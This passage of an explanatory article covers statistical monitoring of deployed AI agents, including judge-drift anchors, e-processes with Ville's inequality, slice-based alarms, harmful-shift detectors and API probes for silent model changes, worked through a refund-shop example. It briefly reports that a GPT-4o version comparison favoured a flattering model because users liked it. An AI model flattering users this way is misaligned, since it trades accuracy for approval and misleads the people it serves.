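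With too few anchors, the method can attribute a change to the wrong source, which can be worse than missing it. In one test with a harsher judge and the smaller anchor set, the monitor on live scores reacted first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 trials. With the larger set and a stricter scoring prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 trials on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

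In half of those trials the product had also got worse, and the method still flagged only the judge. Li designed it this way because a changed judge makes the other alarm untrustworthy. So when the anchors show that the judge has changed, the shop still has to score stored runs from before and after the alarm with the same judge to see whether the agent has declined too.

Anchors also go out of date when the standard changes. If the shop shortens its return deadline, some of the old labels become wrong, and a judge that correctly applies the new policy will appear to have drifted. The experts then have to relabel those conversations.

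### Ranking failures without a baseline

A new agent may have no period of trustworthy behavior to compare with. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, instead rank individual failures by their possible consequences. They adapt four levels from a US military safety standard: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. People investigate catastrophic and critical failures, and software tracks the rest.

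Their test agent audited fictional company documents in 220 runs. Some checks applied fixed rules. Others compared a document with the rest of its run, or a run with all the other runs, and flagged outliers. None used a model judge or required the right answer. The checks produced 10,453 findings, of which 243 went to people.

That reduction is less impressive than it looks. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from hidden files that the test software had counted as documents, which leaves 23. Each check also had a preset severity, and the final ranking followed the presets exactly. The agent's worst known fault, reading every document as an invoice, caused 10,057 findings, and the system ranked them all as marginal and sent none to a person.

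The researchers could still recognize the fault from its pattern, because it produced about 46 findings in every run with almost no variation. A check that fires equally often in every run suggests a permanent defect, while occasional firing suggests an intermittent one. But the method could not find ordinary mistakes. Boston and colleagues planted an error in each of 100 runs, and the checks responded to those runs just as they did to the matching clean ones.

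The refund shop can act on a severe failure without a baseline. If the agent pays a refund to a stranger's card, that one case is enough reason to stop the agent and investigate. A minor problem, such as a clumsy apology, can wait for the monthly count, but someone should look once at any that turns up in every run.

### Privacy and the inspection of real runs

Expert samples, model judges and anchors all require a person or a model to read customers' conversations. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Removing names is often not enough to protect privacy, because the times and details of an agent's actions can still identify a person. Companies may also need consent to share logs that contain personal data, and contracts with business customers can forbid sharing them.

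*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that the standard format for traces should specify from the start what a company records, who may see it and how long it is kept. It also proposes that companies monitor high-risk agents more closely than harmless ones, mainly because logging everything and paying experts to review alarms costs too much. This would also protect privacy, because reviewers would read fewer people's conversations. If the shop reviews every large refund but only 2% of small ones, it must weight the results to correct for that difference before it estimates overall quality.

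Privacy rules can also bias the sample if they let reviewers read only the conversations that customers have reported or agreed to share. Anthropic's engineers faced this kind of limit during the 2025 incident. Deleting personal details can also remove evidence. For example, a reviewer who can't see names may not notice that the agent opened the wrong customer's account.

Anchors are useful only if the shop keeps the same conversations for a long time, but privacy rules favour early deletion. The shop could ask a few hundred customers for permission to keep their conversations, or have its experts write fictional cases modelled on real ones. Fictional anchors would still reveal a change in the judge, but they would be weaker evidence of how accurately it judges real conversations.

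## Deciding when a change is real

Suppose the refund shop judges 200 runs a day and knows that 5% of them normally fail. On Tuesday, 16 fail instead of the usual 10. Chance alone produces 16 or more failures on about 4% of days, so a significance test at the 5% level reports a change. A shop that runs this test every day will get about 16 false alarms a year from an agent that has not changed.

Pooling all runs since launch before each test reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them, because random variation can trigger one each time the growing dataset is retested. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five days, 19% after ten and 37% after 100.

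Web companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a page. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes 10,000 simulated comparisons between two identical versions. The false alarm rate approached 100% when an ordinary test was recomputed at regular intervals. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that, in theory, the rate reaches 100% if the data never run out. This matters for a monitor because it has no planned end.

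### Evidence that allows constant checking

An e-process is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone looks at it. In its simplest form, the shop picks a failure rate it is worried about, say $p_1=10\%$, and compares it with the old rate, $p_0=5\%$. It starts with a value of 1. After each run, it multiplies the value by the probability of the result at the new rate divided by the probability at the old rate:

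$$E_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p_1^{\,y_k}(1-p_1)^{1-y_k}}{p_0^{\,y_k}(1-p_0)^{1-y_k}},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. A failure multiplies the value by $0.10/0.05=2$, and a success multiplies it by $0.90/0.95\approx0.947$. It takes about 13 successes to cancel one failure.

The value behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the failure rate has risen. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is $0.05\times2+0.95\times0.947=1$. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. The general rule is Ville's inequality:

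$$P(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t)\le\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, the shop raises an alarm when the value reaches 100. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 1% over the whole life of the monitor, even if someone checks after every run. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated checks after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Tests of this kind produced false alarms less than 5% of the time, as intended, while the ordinary test went far above 5%.

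If the failure rate really does rise to 10%, ten typical runs contain one failure and nine successes, which multiplies the value by $2\times0.947^9\approx1.23$. At that pace, it reaches 100 after about 220 runs. The general formula is

$$\text{runs}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)=p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

The KL divergence measures how much evidence an average run contributes. It shrinks quickly as the two rates get closer:

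| Failure rate rises from 5% to | Judged runs until the alarm ($\alpha=0.01$) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33 |
| 10% | 220 |
| 7% | 1,200 |
| 6% | 4,600 |

A better statistical test would not shorten these delays much. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that the formula is a lower limit on the average number of runs for any test that has the same false alarm guarantee and is certain to detect the change eventually. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so cutting the false alarm probability $\alpha$ from 1% to 0.1% raises the 220 runs only to about 330.

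The engineer who reads 50 traces a week would need to read about 580 traces to detect a rise in failures from 2% to 4%. That takes almost 12 weeks, but the earlier rule of raising an alarm at three failures in a week gave about four false alarms a year.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds if the chance of failure on each run stays at or below 5% regardless of earlier runs. This is true when runs are independent, but not when failures come in clusters. If the payment service goes down for ten minutes and seven refunds in a row fail, the value grows by a factor of 128 and the alarm sounds, even though the agent is no worse than before. To limit these false alarms, the shop can count all failures from one outage, or all of one customer's requests in a day, as a single result.

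The steps of a single run depend on one another even more. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) use an e-process to stop runs that are likely to fail. A separate model scores each step. They train simple classifiers on a few hundred past runs to estimate the ratio for the whole sequence of scores so far, instead of multiplying step by step. Because that estimate is imperfect, they set the alarm threshold from past successful runs instead of using $1/\alpha$. On one dataset, this kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

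The shop must also know the old failure rate. An estimate of 5% from 1,000 runs has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true rate could have been 6% all along. If it was, a monitor that tests 5% against 6% will raise an alarm after about 4,600 runs even though nothing has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting changes in a single score per interaction, and adds that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn after release. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test against a required success rate, which needs no baseline.

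The choice of alternative also affects which changes the monitor can detect. A monitor that bets on a 10% failure rate gains evidence only if the true rate is above about 7.2%. If the rate rises to 6%, the value keeps shrinking and the alarm will probably never sound. The shop can hedge by running several e-processes at once and monitoring their average. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that this average is itself an e-process. With five equal bets on different rates, the alarm sounds by the time the e-process betting on the correct rate reaches 500. Detecting a rise to 10% then takes up to about 300 runs instead of 220.

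All the figures so far assume that the monitor starts fresh at the moment of the change, but nobody knows when that will be. After 10,000 healthy runs, the monitor's value is so close to zero that it would take about 8,100 runs at the 10% failure rate to get back to 1. The simplest remedy is to restart the monitor every Monday. If the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% a week, the shop should expect at most about one every two years, but each restart discards the evidence gathered before it.

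*E-detectors* (2022) describes a remedy without fixed restarts. One version opens a new bet before every run and adds up the values of all the bets. This changes the guarantee to one about the average number of runs before a false alarm, which is at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 100 would therefore guarantee an average of only 100 runs, half a day's work for this shop. To average 100 days between false alarms, the shop needs a threshold of 20,000, and it would then detect a rise to 10% after about 480 runs or fewer. Keeping the stricter guarantee on the probability of any false alarm often means slower detection, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

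### A small fault in a large average

In early August 2025, Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose a fault of that size hits the refund agent and raises the failure rate on the affected requests from 5% to 50%. Across all traffic, the rate rises only to

$$0.05+0.008\times0.45=0.0536.$$

| What the shop watches | Change in failure rate | Runs needed in the watched group | Total runs by then |
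|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 5% to 5.36% | 34,500 | 34,500 |
| The affected slice alone | 5% to 50% | 6 | 750 |
| 1,000 slices, including the affected one | 5% to 50% | 14 | 1,750 |

The last row allows for the extra chances of a false alarm that come with monitoring 1,000 slices. The shop divides $\alpha$ by 1,000, so each slice has to reach 100,000 before its alarm sounds. That raises the number of affected runs needed only from 6 to 14. If a model judge scores all 1,000 of the shop's daily requests, and the shop can ignore the judge's errors, the sliced monitor finds the fault in under two days, while the overall average takes five weeks.

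The figure for all traffic is also optimistic. It assumes that the shop knows its normal failure rate to within a small fraction of a point and that nothing else moves that rate by 0.36 points during those five weeks. A few extra difficult customers could move it that much.

The shop can watch a slice only if it records the feature that defines the slice. It can group runs by tool, language or type of request, but it probably can't see which of the supplier's servers handled them. An approximate slice still helps. Suppose all the affected requests fall into a group ten times as large as the affected slice, and the failure rate in that group rises to 9.5%. With the threshold for 1,000 slices, the alarm goes off after about 675 runs in that group, or 8,400 in total, a quarter of the time it takes using the overall average.

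Confirming a change in a small slice requires enough judged runs from that slice. If experts judge only a random 200 runs a week, just one or two will come from the affected slice, so collecting 14 takes nearly nine weeks. Sampling more heavily from small slices shortens the wait.

In Zhou and colleagues' method, a tester doesn't have to watch every slice. The tester uses the results so far to pick the next slice to examine, and bets that it falls short of the required success rate. If all sizeable slices meet the requirement, every bet is fair, so the tester can follow any hunch without dividing $\alpha$. Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion in some audits after as few as 20 observations. The method suits expensive human judgments, but it will miss a fault if the tester never thinks to examine the affected slice.

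### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

A rush of unusual requests can set off a monitor that compares new traffic with old, even if the agent handles all of them well. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to prevent such alarms for predictive models. Their method works as follows:

1. When the right answer to a case arrives, the program measures how far off the prediction was.
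2. It ranks this error among the errors on a reference set of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. The program bets against this, so its evidence grows if large errors become more common.
4. A second monitor looks only at the inputs. When it detects a shift, the program gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones.

For the refund shop, a rush of lost parcels would then raise no alarm if the reference set contained enough lost parcels and the errors on them were no larger than before. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor doesn't, the likely cause is that the right answers for familiar-looking inputs have changed.

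Prinster and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which that relation changed. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, *WATCH* raised the alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked an error rate directly. A version without the reweighting was just as fast, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. On medical spending data with a harmless shift in the inputs, only the version without reweighting raised an alarm.

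The main monitor needs the right answer to every case, which the refund shop may wait weeks to get. The mathematics also requires that a new case depend only on which cases came before it, not on their order, a condition the first four versions of the paper omitted. An agent that overwrites old notes with new ones could violate this condition, because its most recent runs would matter more. The experiments used tables and images, not agents.

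Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, monitor a model after release without needing the right answers. They train a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. They then use cases with known answers to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that most cases above it do have large errors. After release, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when even a cautious estimate of that share exceeds its earlier level.

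The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately. In tests with artificial shifts, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, yet the monitor caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught 67%, with 41% false alarms. The researchers also trained models to predict incomes from US census data for one state and year, then applied them to other states and years. Here the monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, with 1.9% false alarms. An alarm was therefore strong evidence of harm, but because the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm was only weak evidence that there was no harm.

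The false alarm guarantee holds only if cases that look difficult but turn out fine do not become more common. If customers start writing longer and angrier messages about simple problems, the monitor might classify those cases as difficult.

A larger problem for agents is that the second model has learned the errors of a fixed predictor. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model with a worse one and customers keep asking for the same things, the predicted errors stay the same. The method can warn of an increase in hard requests, but not of a decline in the agent's performance. Like the measures that Solozobov tested, it also misses customers with intact bottles who write exactly like customers with leaking ones. The shop could also train the second model on traces, which would show retries and missing data, but those experiments don't test this.

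### Probes for a rented model

The shop can test directly whether the supplier has changed its model. Along with the text, some suppliers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record these numbers. The numbers fluctuate even if the model is unchanged, so the test compares averages from two periods:

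$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. To find out whether $S$ is unusually large, the program repeatedly shuffles the responses from both periods and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as big.

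The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 at telling original models from slightly altered ones, compared with 0.878 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking every hour for a year costs $0.14 with this test and $332 with the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 model services from ten suppliers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None were at OpenAI, and 34 affected models with openly published weights, whose users might expect the most stability. No supplier confirmed a specific change. The researchers counted a change only when $S$ was very large both in absolute terms and compared with its recent history. This rule is cautious, but it has no formal false alarm guarantee.

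In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model from its output alone. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return log probabilities. At temperature 0, a model gives the same first token every time for most prompts. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that it always gives the same one.

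The program finds such prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, then collects three answers to each at every check. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. Relying on a single prompt would therefore cause many false alarms, so the program averages over all five. In live use, the researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

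The method scored 0.9 on altered models and cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only the output scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public log about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one on January 29, 2026. The researchers found no usable prompts for about a quarter of the services they searched.

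Neither test shows whether a change matters to customers. A one-step fine-tune can shift the probabilities after the letter "x" without changing any refund decision. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens.

The tests can also miss harmful changes. If a routing error sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, a probe sent every hour will hit one of those servers about once every five days, which barely moves the average. The probes also bypass the shop's own harness, tools and memory.

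Probes are most useful for deciding when to investigate further and for finding causes. When a probe detects a change, the shop can rerun its benchmark and have experts judge extra runs that week. When quality has already fallen, the date of a detected change helps explain the drop. The interview company whose scores jumped in late May without any logged release could have used a probe to check its suspicion about the supplier, if its model supported such a test.

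### Old and new versions side by side

All the monitors above compare one period with another, and customers, tools and standards can change in between. If the shop instead assigns customers at random to an old and a new version of the agent during the same weeks, both versions get the same mix of tasks, the same databases and the same policy. In the notation used earlier for quality, the difference between them is

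$$Q_t^{\text{new}}-Q_t^{\text{old}}=\sum_x p_t(x)\left[q_t^{\text{new}}(x)-q_t^{\text{old}}(x)\right].$$

Both versions receive the same task mix $p_t$, so a surge of hard requests lowers both scores and cannot by itself make one version look worse than the other. It can still change the size of the gap between the scores if the versions differ mainly on hard requests.

Monitoring companies have begun to sell tools for comparing versions of an agent on real traffic. According to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026), Datadog is adding such a feature so that teams no longer depend only on test sets prepared in advance.

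Comparing two versions takes more data than testing one against a known failure rate, because the shop has to estimate both rates. Suppose the old version fails on 5% of requests and the new one on 10%. If both versions had the same failure rate, the rate that best fits these results would be 7.5%, so the shop needs enough runs to rule that out. With $\alpha=0.01$, this takes about 500 runs per version, or 1,000 in total, compared with 220 when the shop knows the old rate exactly.

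A gradual rollout limits the number of customers who get a bad version. At 1% of 1,000 daily requests, the new version handles ten a day. A fault that makes half of its runs fail would show up within a day, but a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% would take about three weeks to detect. At 10% of traffic, detecting that rise would take two or three days. The shop can move past the 1% stage quickly once it has ruled out severe faults, but should stay longer at 10%. At each stage, the shop can detect only changes in what it measures. For example, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o versions favoured the flattering one because users liked it.

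If the agent has memory, each version needs its own copy of the stored notes. If both versions share one store, bad notes from the new version will also affect the old one and hide part of the difference between them. The shop should also assign each customer, rather than each request, to one version, so that nobody switches versions halfway through a dispute.

The method works well for changes the shop makes itself, such as a new prompt, and for a planned switch of models while the supplier still offers the old one. It can't isolate a silent change by the supplier if both versions use the same rented model, because both will get worse together. In that case, probing the model can help distinguish the supplier's change from a change in what customers want.

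In the earlier Christmas example, the success rate fell from 84% to 75% after a prompt edit. If a tenth of customers had kept the old prompt and their success rate had also fallen to 75%, the shop would have known that the edit was not to blame.
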